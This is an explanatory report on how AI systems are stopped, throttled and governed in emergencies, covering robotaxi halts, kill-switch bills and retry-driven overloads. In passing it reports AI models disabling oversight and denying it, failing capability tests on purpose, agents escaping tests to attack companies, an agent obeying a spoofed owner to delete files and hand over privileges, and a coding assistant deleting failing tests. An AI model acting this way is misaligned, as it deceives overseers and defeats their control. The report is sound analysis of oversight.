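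Koopman's advice to wait for remote staff still holds after a collision. A car that may have someone under it should stay put however long the reply takes. But the blackout shows that other waits need a time limit and a fallback. If a junction's traffic lights are out and a car has had no reply after, say, 30 seconds, it could take its turn as a human driver would, or park in the nearest clear space.

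### Fleet stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service also stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police reported no injuries, but some cars were involved in minor collisions. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) attributed the halts to safety stops triggered by a suspected system failure.

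Each robotaxi needs a safe state that it can reach without a network connection. During the outage described in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), one passenger's car stopped on an elevated ring road, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. He could open the doors but stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing. Customer service didn't answer his calls. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had probably lost contact with the company's central system and should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. If he is right about the cause, an order from headquarters to park would not have reached them.

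A harmless stop can become a problem if it lasts too long. After the San Francisco fireworks on 4 July 2026, crowds and closed roads trapped about a dozen Waymo cars. Some stood so long that their batteries ran out, so they became obstacles that could not drive away when the road cleared. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reported that tow trucks had to remove some of the cars.

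California's new rules address some of these fleet problems. Emergency officials can declare an "avoidance area", and the company must direct its cars to leave it or stay out. Companies must also report when their vehicles become immobilised, and the state can limit the size of a fleet, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. However, the definition of a minimal risk condition still describes a single vehicle, so a hundred of a company's cars could each meet it while together blocking a city's main roads.

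### The EU AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act sets a broader rule for high-risk systems, meaning those used for purposes that the Act lists as posing serious risks to people, or built into certain regulated products. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so what it requires for a particular system is open to argument.

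Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but Article 15 does not require a fail-safe plan.

Neither article applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Of the three systems in the table, the triage aid is most clearly affected, because the list includes emergency patient triage. A general chatbot is not normally high-risk, and the Act largely leaves driverless cars to the EU's vehicle legislation.

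The Act does not define a safe state, so a provider could call a blank screen a safe state without showing how long the hospital can manage with one. The Act also does not distinguish between stopping one copy of a system and stopping every copy at once. Perez lists what counts as a safe state and who may order the stop among the hard questions that stopping requirements usually leave unresolved. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully set out what a stop must preserve or when the system may start again.

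The Act leaves technical detail to European standards, and the European Commission proposed the postponement largely because those standards were late. Existing standards from other fields don't supply that detail. J3016 describes a stopped car but does not address whether it is safe, and ISO 13850 forbids additional hazards but gives no way to measure them. Until better standards exist, a hospital buying a triage aid could ask the supplier to complete the table above, stating how long each function can tolerably be absent and naming the person who takes over.

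## Deciding how far to go and who may order it

When an AI system misbehaves, its operators usually have to choose how to respond before they know how dangerous it is. A graded response gives them an ordered set of measures, from closer monitoring to full shutdown.

### From monitoring to full shutdown

The table shows six grades for an AI agent that handles refunds at an online shop.

| Grade | What the operators do |
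| --- | --- |
| Closer monitoring | Have a person read a sample of the agent's refunds every hour |
| Throttling its volume | Limit it to ten refunds an hour |
| Throttling its capabilities | Let it draft refunds, but have a person pay them |
| Suspending some users | Block the customers who have found a way to trick it |
| Hold | Prevent it from taking any new action, but keep its memory |
| Full shutdown | End the program, revoke its passwords and hand refunds to staff |

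Operators need not start with the mildest grade of intervention. If an agent is overpaying customers, a limit of ten refunds an hour keeps losses small. But if it is emailing the customer database to a stranger, operators should go straight to a full shutdown, because the leak takes only one email and a limit of ten an hour would not prevent it.

Monitoring helps only if it leaves enough time to intervene further. Perez cites Dhodapkar and Pishori's *SafetyDrift* (2026), whose monitor detected 94.7 percent of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. An agent can take four steps in a few seconds, which is enough time for software to throttle it but probably not for a person who first has to read an alert.

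### When a stop beats a throttle

Suppose that a system may be dangerous, and that if it is, it will do harm of 100 unless someone acts. A full stop would prevent 80 percent of the harm, but would cost 4 in lost service. A throttle would prevent 40 percent and cost 0.5. If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, the expected net benefits are:

- Stop: 80p − 4
- Throttle: 40p − 0.5

The stop is better than doing nothing when 80p is more than 4, which means p is above 5 percent. The throttle is better than doing nothing when p is above 1.25 percent. The stop is better than the throttle when its extra benefit, 40p, is more than the extra loss it causes, 3.5, which means p is above 8.75 percent.

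| Chance of danger | Net benefit of throttle | Net benefit of stop | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | −0.1 | −3.2 | Keep monitoring |
| 3% | 0.7 | −1.6 | Throttle |
| 7% | 2.3 | 1.6 | Throttle |
| 20% | 7.5 | 12 | Stop |

At 7 percent, operators who compared the stop only with doing nothing would choose it, although the throttle is better.

With these numbers, an operator who stops systems whenever the chance of danger is 10 percent will make the right decision each time, even though nine out of ten stops will turn out to be false stops, where there was no danger. A reviewer who counts false stops without considering how much harm each one did would wrongly conclude that this operator is too cautious.

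The result depends heavily on how much harm stopping would do. If a program controls hospital ventilators and stopping it would do 60 units of harm instead of 4, stopping is better than doing nothing only above 75 percent. A fallback that reduces this harm to 10 would lower the threshold to 12.5 percent, so preparing one makes it reasonable to stop the system earlier.

### Delay, irreversible harm and bad estimates

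The calculation treats the choice as a single decision, but operators can also wait and investigate. Suppose an hour's work would tell them for certain whether the system is dangerous, but a stop at the end of that hour would prevent only 50 percent of the harm. They would then stop the system only if it was dangerous, so the expected benefit of waiting is p × (50 − 4), or 46p. This is better than an immediate stop only if p is below about 12 percent. Above that, stopping immediately is better.

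Operators could also throttle the system while they investigate. If the throttle slows the harm enough for a later stop to prevent 70 percent of it, the expected benefit is 66p − 0.5, which is higher than that of an immediate stop for p up to 25 percent. Throttling can therefore help more by giving operators time to investigate than by preventing harm directly. But they need some reason to think that it will slow this particular danger.

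Irreversible harm is harder to weigh. An operator can usually restart a system after a false stop, but deaths after a missed stop are permanent. One response is to assign such harms a much larger number. If the possible harm is 10,000 instead of 100, stopping is better than throttling once the probability of harm exceeds 0.0875 percent, which is less than 1 in 1,000. Nobody can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 500 from 1 in 5,000 during an emergency, so for the worst harms it is better to agree in advance on events that trigger a stop without any estimate, such as an agent disabling its own monitoring.

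For lesser harms, an uncertain estimate can still be useful. If engineers think the chance of danger is equally likely to be 2 percent or 20 percent, they can use the average, 11 percent, which favours the stop. The system may have distorted the evidence, which is a bigger problem than uncertainty. Perez cites experiments in which models disabled their oversight and later denied it, or deliberately failed tests of their abilities. A low estimate based on the system's reports about itself therefore deserves little trust.

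The calculation also ignores who bears the costs and harms. Suppose a company would bear the full cost of a stop but only a tenth of the harm, with the public bearing the rest. The stop would then be worth it to the company only if the chance of harm were above 50 percent, instead of 5. A government official may have the opposite bias, since voters would blame her for a catastrophe but might never trace problems at a hospital back to her order to stop the system.

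### Hesitation and overreaction

On 16 September 2026, Republican Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy said this would cause further delay, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

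Delay can be dangerous because an agent can copy a set of passwords in seconds, while a court needs days to hear a case. Perez argues that existing legal institutions can stop a system once its harm is visible, but are weak against catastrophes that unfold too fast for a court or agency to build a record. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research institute RAND, warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. In the calculation above, the 80 percent that a stop can prevent would keep shrinking during the delay.

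The fear of overreaction is also reasonable. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that would have required a shutdown capability. He objected to applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" regardless of context, as quoted in R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction*. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face had criticised the bill, partly for "technically infeasible requirements". These companies would have had to pay for compliance, so their view of what is feasible is not neutral.

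Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate having a switch from using it. Kennedy would let the companies decide whether to use it. A hospital surely wants to be able to turn off prescription software that has started recommending the wrong doses. Paul's example is a weak argument against having the switch, but a good one for making sure pharmacists can still check prescriptions by hand.

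### Perez's evidence on missed stops

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database offers some evidence on missed stops. Roughly 80 percent of the cases in the study involved no stop. Two language models coded the cases independently, following a protocol he had fixed in advance.

He also examined what was missing in cases where a stop was possible but did not happen. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody could usually have intervened, but nobody had clear authority to. With vehicles, robots and agents, the technical ability to stop the system was mostly missing. If this is right, legally empowering officials to order a stop would help most with the first group, and legally requiring companies to build the means of stopping would help most with the second.

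Two language models can share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The database also relies largely on press reports, so if a company switched off a faulty system without publicizing it, the incident could be recorded as having no stop. Perez found that stops became more common as systems became more autonomous, but this may be partly because the systems cause different kinds of harm. A crashed car has to come off the road, but there is nothing obvious to switch off once a deepfake has spread.

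The study cannot show that false stops are rare, because a database of harms done by AI is unlikely to include systems that somebody switched off unnecessarily. To compare false stops with failures to stop, researchers would need companies' own records of every stop they made or considered, with a later judgement on whether the danger was real.

### Who may give the order

Perez separates four questions about the power to stop a system: what people can technically interrupt, who may order it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. Engineers who build a switch have answered only the first question.

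Failing to settle who may order a shutdown can be dangerous. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) describes a case, cited by Perez, in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and transfer its administrative privileges to him. An agent's stop command should only stop it. A company could let any engineer on duty pause an agent, which is easy to reverse, but require a second person to approve deleting its files.

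Few laws address how far an intervention should go or who may order it. Even the seven AI governance instruments in which Perez found binding stopping requirements leave large gaps. The EU AI Act obliges organisations that use high-risk systems to suspend them in some circumstances, but does not specify who may order a suspension or on what evidence. A Korean law provides for an emergency shutdown of intelligent information services, but only when a government agency requests it. Perez found no AI-specific instrument in the United States that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. He also found that none of the leading developers' safety frameworks provides for halting a running model.

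A government may use a poorly suited power if it has no better one. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, including Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A method of bypassing the safeguards had prompted the order, and an official with a graded set of powers could have ordered something narrower, such as blocking that method.

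### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create such a power in the United States. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

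The Department of Homeland Security would have to make rules requiring these companies to be able to do four things:

- stop inference, meaning stop the model from processing requests;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

Throttling is missing from this list, although Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* both describe it as a required capability. The bill would only require the secretary of homeland security to consider mandating a graduated framework, which would include throttling, disabling a capability, and moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. The secretary could therefore satisfy the bill with rules that provide for stopping but leave out every fallback.

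The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of these would qualify:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
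- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

If the secretary had to wait for deaths or economic damage, the order would come after the disaster. The last trigger allows a much earlier order, but it is very broad. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make a program look finished is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and companies regularly see minor misbehaviour of this kind. What the trigger covered would depend largely on how the secretary interpreted it.

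The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, using an unreleased model. The secretary might therefore have had no power to act on the incident that Lieu and Moran cited when they introduced the bill.

An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". This would allow a mild measure for a mild incident, but the secretary would not have to weigh the harm the order itself might do. The risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, is listed only among the matters to consider when making the general rules.

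California's bill SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, dealt with this risk differently. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, and to take into account possible disruption to critical infrastructure when doing so. Developers would have had to weigh that risk in the middle of an emergency, whereas ISO 13850 makes machine designers address it beforehand. The federal bill is closer to ISO 13850 because officials would consider the risk while writing the rules, but this helps only if they then require companies to prepare fallbacks.

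After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its telemetry (the data recorded about its operation). Investigators need these records, and the company could not safely restart the system without the weights. The company would also have to notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which the department would verify by audit or inspection. Notice helps people who depend on the system, but a hospital that learns of a shutdown after it has happened will still need its own fallback.

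The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as refusal, and the request would not suspend the order. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill sets no conditions for lifting an order once the danger has passed, so a mistaken stop could last longer than it should.

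In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast. The AI Emergency Button Act has shown no sign of progress since Paul's objection. One senator can block a request for unanimous consent, so the objection is weak evidence of how the full Senate would vote.

A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could act before an incident occurred, but would be relying on a forecast, with all the problems of estimating p.

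### California's proposed shutdown power

Two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom returned to the idea of a kill switch. His executive order of 18 September 2026 gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The order did not require companies to install a kill switch. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) linked his change of position to public alarm over agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other companies.

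*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations that include a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and a duty on companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models. The state would use its power when a company refuses to contain its own system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This division of labour is sensible. The company knows its system best and can act fastest, but it may wait too long because the public bears most of the harm.

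UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control before issuing an order. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat. The order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would lift it when the imminent danger had passed, and the state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its guidance.

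On paper this is better than the federal bill because officials could act before an incident and orders would not be open-ended. But the least restrictive measure is not always the least harmful. Blocking half of an AI system's users restricts it less than moving everyone to a backup, but could do more damage if the blocked half includes hospitals. A better rule would require the measure that removes the threat with the least total harm.

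Officials can order a stop in time only if they know about the danger. The federal bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident. California's experts recommended cutting the state's limit for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. Even 48 hours is too long to wait when an agent is already attacking another company, so the state would also need a way for the victim to alert officials.

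None of this is law yet. California's recommendations need legislation, and lawmakers can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026. Congress could also limit what the state may do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas including audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would leave in place state laws that are more protective.

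### RAND's proposals for a loss of control

A legal power to stop a system is of little use if people can't agree that an emergency has begun. Somani and colleagues studied emergencies in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. In 2025 they found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Developers' safety frameworks were inconsistent on escalation, and detection relied mostly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking.

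They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Governments should improve information sharing, track computing resources and consider making developers report risks and incidents. They should also create ways for developers' employees to disclose problems without retaliation, because an engineer may see the danger before her employer will admit it.

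The trigger lists in the 2026 bills are meant to supply the missing thresholds, but they mostly cover when a government may step in. A company has to act first, so it needs lower thresholds of its own. For example, it might pause an agent after one unexplained attempt to reach an outside network and shut it down after a second.

Somani and colleagues recommend rapid, flexible containment measures, with well-defined escalation protocols and regular exercises. They do not claim that these would be enough, because containing a capable system also requires technical advances that nobody has made yet. But many of the delays in an emergency aren't technical. An exercise at three in the morning would quickly show whether the engineer on duty knows that she may stop the system without first contacting the chief executive.

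## Throttling without causing an overload or hidden loss of quality

A company that throttles its chatbot might limit it to 600 questions a second instead of 900, give it less thinking time for each question, or stop it from running code. A limit on requests can overload the system it is meant to protect, because refused users and programs try again. Reducing thinking time or capabilities is less likely to cause an overload, but it can make answers worse without anyone noticing.

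### How a lower limit can raise traffic

Suppose an AI service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 900. Its operators suspect a fault and cut the limit to 600. Clients, the programs that send the requests, retry a refused request up to three times, so a request fails only after four refusals.

Let p be the chance that the service refuses any one attempt. If refusals are independent of each other, a request fails with probability p⁴. The service accepts 600 requests a second, so

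900(1 − p⁴) = 600

This gives p⁴ = 1/3, so p is about 0.76. The service accepts only about 24 percent of attempts, so clients make about 2,500 attempts a second. Cutting the limit by a third has therefore nearly tripled traffic. The retries don't help users as a group, because 600 requests succeed and 300 fail each second, just as they would without retries.

Each refusal also uses some computing. If refusing a request takes a tenth as much computing as answering one, the 1,900 refusals use as much as 190 answers, so 600 answers and 1,900 refusals together need a capacity of 790. A service with a capacity of 1,000 can handle that, but not if the fault has reduced its capacity to 700. The load can be heavier still, because Google's *Handling Overload*, a chapter in the company's handbook for engineers who run large services, warns that refusing a request can take almost as much computing as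 answering it when the answer is a quick look-up in memory.

When several layers of software each retry failed requests, the attempts multiply. Another Google chapter, *Addressing Cascading Failures*, describes a web page and two servers behind it, each of which tries four times. One click can then send 64 attempts to the database behind them. If an AI agent does the clicking and also tries four times, the database can receive 256 attempts.

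### Metastable failure

If the operators now lift the limit, traffic may stay high instead of falling back to 900 as they might expect. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for an overload that continues after its cause has gone. A trigger, such as a surge in requests or a loss of capacity, overloads the system, and the overload starts a feedback loop that sustains it. For example, slow answers lead clients to retry, and the retries make answers slower still.

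For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports for such failures. When they presented the work, they gave the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from another program cuts its capacity to 600. Clients start retrying, which doubles the load to 1,400. The overload continues after the interference ends, because capacity returns only to 1,000.

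A service that can handle 1,000 requests a second may fail to clear the backlog even when only 700 new ones arrive each second, because an overloaded service does a lot of useless work. If a client gives up after 10 seconds and its request spends 11 seconds in a queue, the service may still compute an answer that nobody is waiting for, even though the client has already sent the request again.

Refusals can have the same effect. In the worst case in our example, clients try each of the 900 requests four times, making 3,600 attempts a second. If a refusal takes more than about 28 percent as much capacity as an answer, refusing every attempt uses up the service's entire capacity of 1,000 answers a second. The service then answers nobody, so every client keeps retrying, and the overload continues even after the limit is lifted.

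Huang and colleagues prove that a metastable failure cannot occur if the normal load is below a stable threshold:

stable threshold = normal capacity ÷ (w₁ × w₂)

Here w₁ is the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the load, and w₂ is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. Three retries can multiply the load by four. If capacity does not shrink, the threshold in our example is 1,000 ÷ 4 = 250, well below the normal load of 900. The service will not necessarily fail at that load, but a large or long enough trigger could make it fail.

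A retry budget lets a system handle more load before retries overload it. Google's clients retry a request only while retries make up less than 10 percent of the requests they send. According to Google, this limits traffic to about 1.1 times what it would be without retries, compared with almost 3 times when the only rule is a maximum of three attempts per request.

| With the limit cut to 600 | Up to three retries | 10% retry budget |
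| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts a second | 2,500 | 990 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 24% | 61% |
| Requests that fail each second | 300 | 300 |
| Stable threshold | 250 | 909 |

The budget moves the threshold to just above the normal load, without increasing the number of requests answered. The margin is so thin that losing 1 percent of capacity would use it up.

Huang and colleagues found 21 probable metastable failures in the public reports and described another from inside Twitter. They attributed at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade to such failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures they studied, and one at IBM lasted over three days. They had to judge from incomplete reports, and companies tend to publish them only for serious outages, so these figures do not measure how often an ordinary throttle goes wrong.

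Brooker (2021) thinks Bronson and colleagues overstated the novelty of metastable failures, because control engineers and hospital planners have long known about such problems. Operators can therefore draw on older knowledge from those fields. But Bronson and colleagues said nobody had a systematic way to protect a system from metastable failures it had not yet experienced. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, made some progress by combining queueing theory, simulation and small test services to predict when a service is vulnerable. Operators can use such a model to choose a limit before an emergency.

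### What differs for language models

The incidents for which Huang and colleagues give dates happened between 2011 and 2021, before chatbots were widely used. Language models have the same problem with retries, but they use computing resources differently.

Refusing a request to a language model takes little compute compared with writing a long answer, so a service wastes more on answers that clients abandon than on refusals. Suppose a model takes 40 seconds to write a report on a quiet day and 70 seconds on a busy one, and clients give up after 60. On the busy day, no report arrives in time, although the servers are working at full capacity, and every client sends the request again. The service should therefore stop writing an answer as soon as the client gives up.

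Model servers also keep a cache of results from processing earlier text, so they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation before each reply. A server loses its cache when it restarts. Suppose a reply takes 1 unit of computing with the cache and 10 without it, and 90 percent of replies can use it. The average is then 1.9 units per reply. After a restart it is 10, so the same number of requests requires more than five times as much computing. A throttle that relies on restarting servers can therefore cause a shortage of computing capacity.

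Agents make retries harder to count. When a request fails, a person may leave it for a while, but an agent can immediately reword it, try another tool or start a second agent. A retry budget would miss these attempts because the service treats each one as a new request, but they would count towards a budget for the whole task, such as 50 model calls that the agent can use in any way.

### Limiting requests safely

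Refusing a request as soon as it arrives uses the fewest resources. Putting it in a long queue only postpones the refusal. In Google's example, a full queue holds ten times as many requests as the server can process at once. If each request takes 100 milliseconds to process, a new one takes 1.1 seconds, most of it spent waiting. With the same queue, a language model that needs 30 seconds for each answer would take five and a half minutes, and many users would have left by then. For steady traffic, Google recommends queuing no more than half as many requests as are in progress.

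Clients can also hold back requests. In Google's system, a client starts to do so once it has sent twice as many requests as the service has accepted. With a limit of 600 requests a second, roughly 1,200 attempts a second would reach the service. The rest would fail on the clients' own machines without using the service's resources.

A service that has to refuse some requests should start with work that can wait. Google sorts requests into four classes by how much harm a failure would do, and refuses the least important first. Any requests made while handling another request inherit its class. An AI company could keep answering hospital staff while it delays overnight summaries of old documents. It should put commands to stop the system in the highest class, or preferably give them a separate channel, because throttling could otherwise keep a stop command from arriving in time. Limits for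 each customer also help, since they prevent one company's runaway agents from using up everyone's share.

When a service refuses a request, its reply should indicate whether and when to retry. If only one server is busy, the client can retry immediately because another may have room. When most servers are busy, Google's service replies "overloaded; don't retry". If recovery is expected, a service can instead give clients a time to return, but it should not give them all the same time. If it refuses 300 requests a second for a minute and tells all 18,000 clients to return at noon, they will overload it again. If they return at random times over the next ten minutes, they add only 30 requests a second to the usual 900, keeping the total below a capacity of 1,000.

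Well-designed clients spread out their retries automatically. They wait longer after each failure, perhaps one second, then two, then four, and add a random delay so that they don't all retry at once. Engineers call this randomized exponential backoff. It gives a short overload time to pass, but during a long one the retries still arrive, so a retry budget is still necessary.

Operators then have to restore the load without starting the cycle again, and they may first need to cut it far below its normal level. In an example from Google, a service that normally handles 10,000 requests a second begins to crash at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 does not stop the crashes, because most of the servers are already down. If only 10 percent of them are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000. Charapko (2024) describes a similar service, with a capacity of 1,000 and a normal load of 750, that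 recovers only when the load drops below 500.

During a test at Twitter, engineers cut the load on a struggling service three times. The share of successful requests eventually stopped falling, but according to Huang and colleagues it stayed below target for many minutes until the service restarted. The feedback came from memory use rather than retries. Longer queues had filled the servers' memory, and the servers then spent so much time clearing it that the queues grew.

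When all of a service's servers are crashing, Google advises fixing the trigger, admitting perhaps 1 percent of traffic, waiting until most servers are healthy, and then raising the load gradually. Fixing the trigger first keeps the service from failing again as soon as traffic returns, and the wait gives caches time to fill.

### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, an emergency switch at Google worked, but restarting the affected program overloaded a database. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's full incident report. The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within its quota. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, Google's systems received a policy change with blank fields and copied it around the world within seconds. The blank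 fields caused Service Control to crash everywhere.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The code that crashed had a "red button" to turn it off, and they had pressed it in every region within 40 minutes of the first crashes. Smaller regions recovered first. In the large us-central1 region, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all read from. Google had not given the copies randomized exponential backoff. Engineers limited how quickly new copies could start and sent some of the traffic to other databases. Full recovery in us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

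Google's preliminary report (Google, 2025) gives slightly different times, with the incident starting at 10:49, every region except us-central1 recovering by 12:48, and the incident ending at 13:49. In both accounts, us-central1, where the database was overloaded, recovered last. A limit on restarts would have been most useful when engineers pressed the red button, and they could have prepared one in advance because they had built the button themselves.

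The outage also took down the page where Google reports outages, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. Waymo's hotline failed in much the same way during the San Francisco blackout.

Google promised to audit its systems for randomized backoff and to change Service Control so that requests still go through if a check stops working. That is sensible for a quota, since the worst result is probably that some customers use more than their share. But if the check prevents an AI agent from sending out private data, its failure should block the agent, and the designers should plan what happens to the agent's work.

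### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage in the company's Northern Virginia region. At 11:48 p.m. on 19 October 2025, a fault in automated software erased the network address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Engineers restored the address at 2:25 a.m., less than three hours later, but then needed more than eleven hours to restore one of the services that depended on DynamoDB.

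A program in EC2, which rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes with the help of DynamoDB. Without a lease, a server cannot take on new virtual machines. Many leases had expired during the outage, and when DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew them all. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the description of a metastable failure, because the retries kept the overload going after the trigger had gone.

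| Pacific time, 20 October | Stage of recovery |
| --- | --- |
| 2:25 a.m. | DynamoDB's address is back, but EC2 cannot renew its leases |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers throttle incoming work and restart some of the program's machines to clear their queues |
| 5:28 a.m. | All leases are in place, and some new virtual machines start |
| 6:21 a.m. | A backlog of network settings leaves new machines without a connection |
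| 10:36 a.m. | The backlog is gone and network settings arrive at normal speed |
| 11:23 a.m. | Engineers begin to relax the throttles |
| 1:50 p.m. | EC2 is working normally |

AWS had no established procedure for recovering from the collapse, and its engineers tried several measures before the one that worked at 4:14. They waited almost an hour after network settings had returned to normal before they began lifting the throttle, then removed it gradually over nearly two and a half hours. Removing it at 5:28, when the leases were back, might have sent even more new machines into the backlog of network settings.

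An automatic safety measure made matters worse the same night. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, remove any machine that fails a health test. Some new machines alternated between failing and passing because their network settings had not arrived. The extra tests overloaded the testing system, which then began removing healthy capacity from service. Engineers switched off automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. and turned it back on at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered.

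AWS also throttled some work on Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on demand. Lambda was short of machines, so engineers throttled jobs that could wait and kept capacity for requests that needed an immediate answer. AWS has since said it will limit incoming work based on queue length, restrict how much capacity a load balancer can remove, and test lease recovery at scale. A limit that responds to the queue is better than a fixed one because nobody can know beforehand how much work a partly recovered system can handle.

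### Less computing for each request

A service can avoid refusing people by giving everyone an answer that takes fewer resources to produce. Google's handbook suggests searching only part of an index or leaving out pictures. Search engine users may not mind either change.

Quality loss is harder to see in language models. Many models reason at length before they answer, and operators can reduce this reasoning to save computing power. This has little effect on answers to simple questions, but answers to hard ones may be wrong more often while sounding just as fluent.

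Suppose 80 percent of questions are easy, and the model gets 98 percent of them right with either full or reduced effort. It gets 80 percent of the hard questions right with full effort and 45 percent with reduced effort. Reducing effort lowers overall accuracy from about 94 percent to 87 percent, which might look acceptable on a dashboard, but someone with a hard question now has a 55 percent chance of getting a wrong answer, up from 20 percent.

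Retries can also cancel the computing that throttling saves. Suppose a full-effort attempt at a hard question uses 10 units of computing and succeeds 80 percent of the time. A correct answer then takes 12.5 units on average. If a reduced-effort attempt uses 6 units and succeeds 45 percent of the time, users who keep asking until they get a correct answer use 13.3 units on average. The throttle still saves computing on easy questions, but it adds load on hard ones and wastes people's time. This assumes that users can recognise a wrong answer. Those who can't won't ask again, so they add no extra load, but they may act on the wrong answer.

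Operators who reduce reasoning effort should measure accuracy on hard questions separately and count how often people repeat a request. They should also tell users when effort is reduced and let those with important work wait for full effort.

### Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

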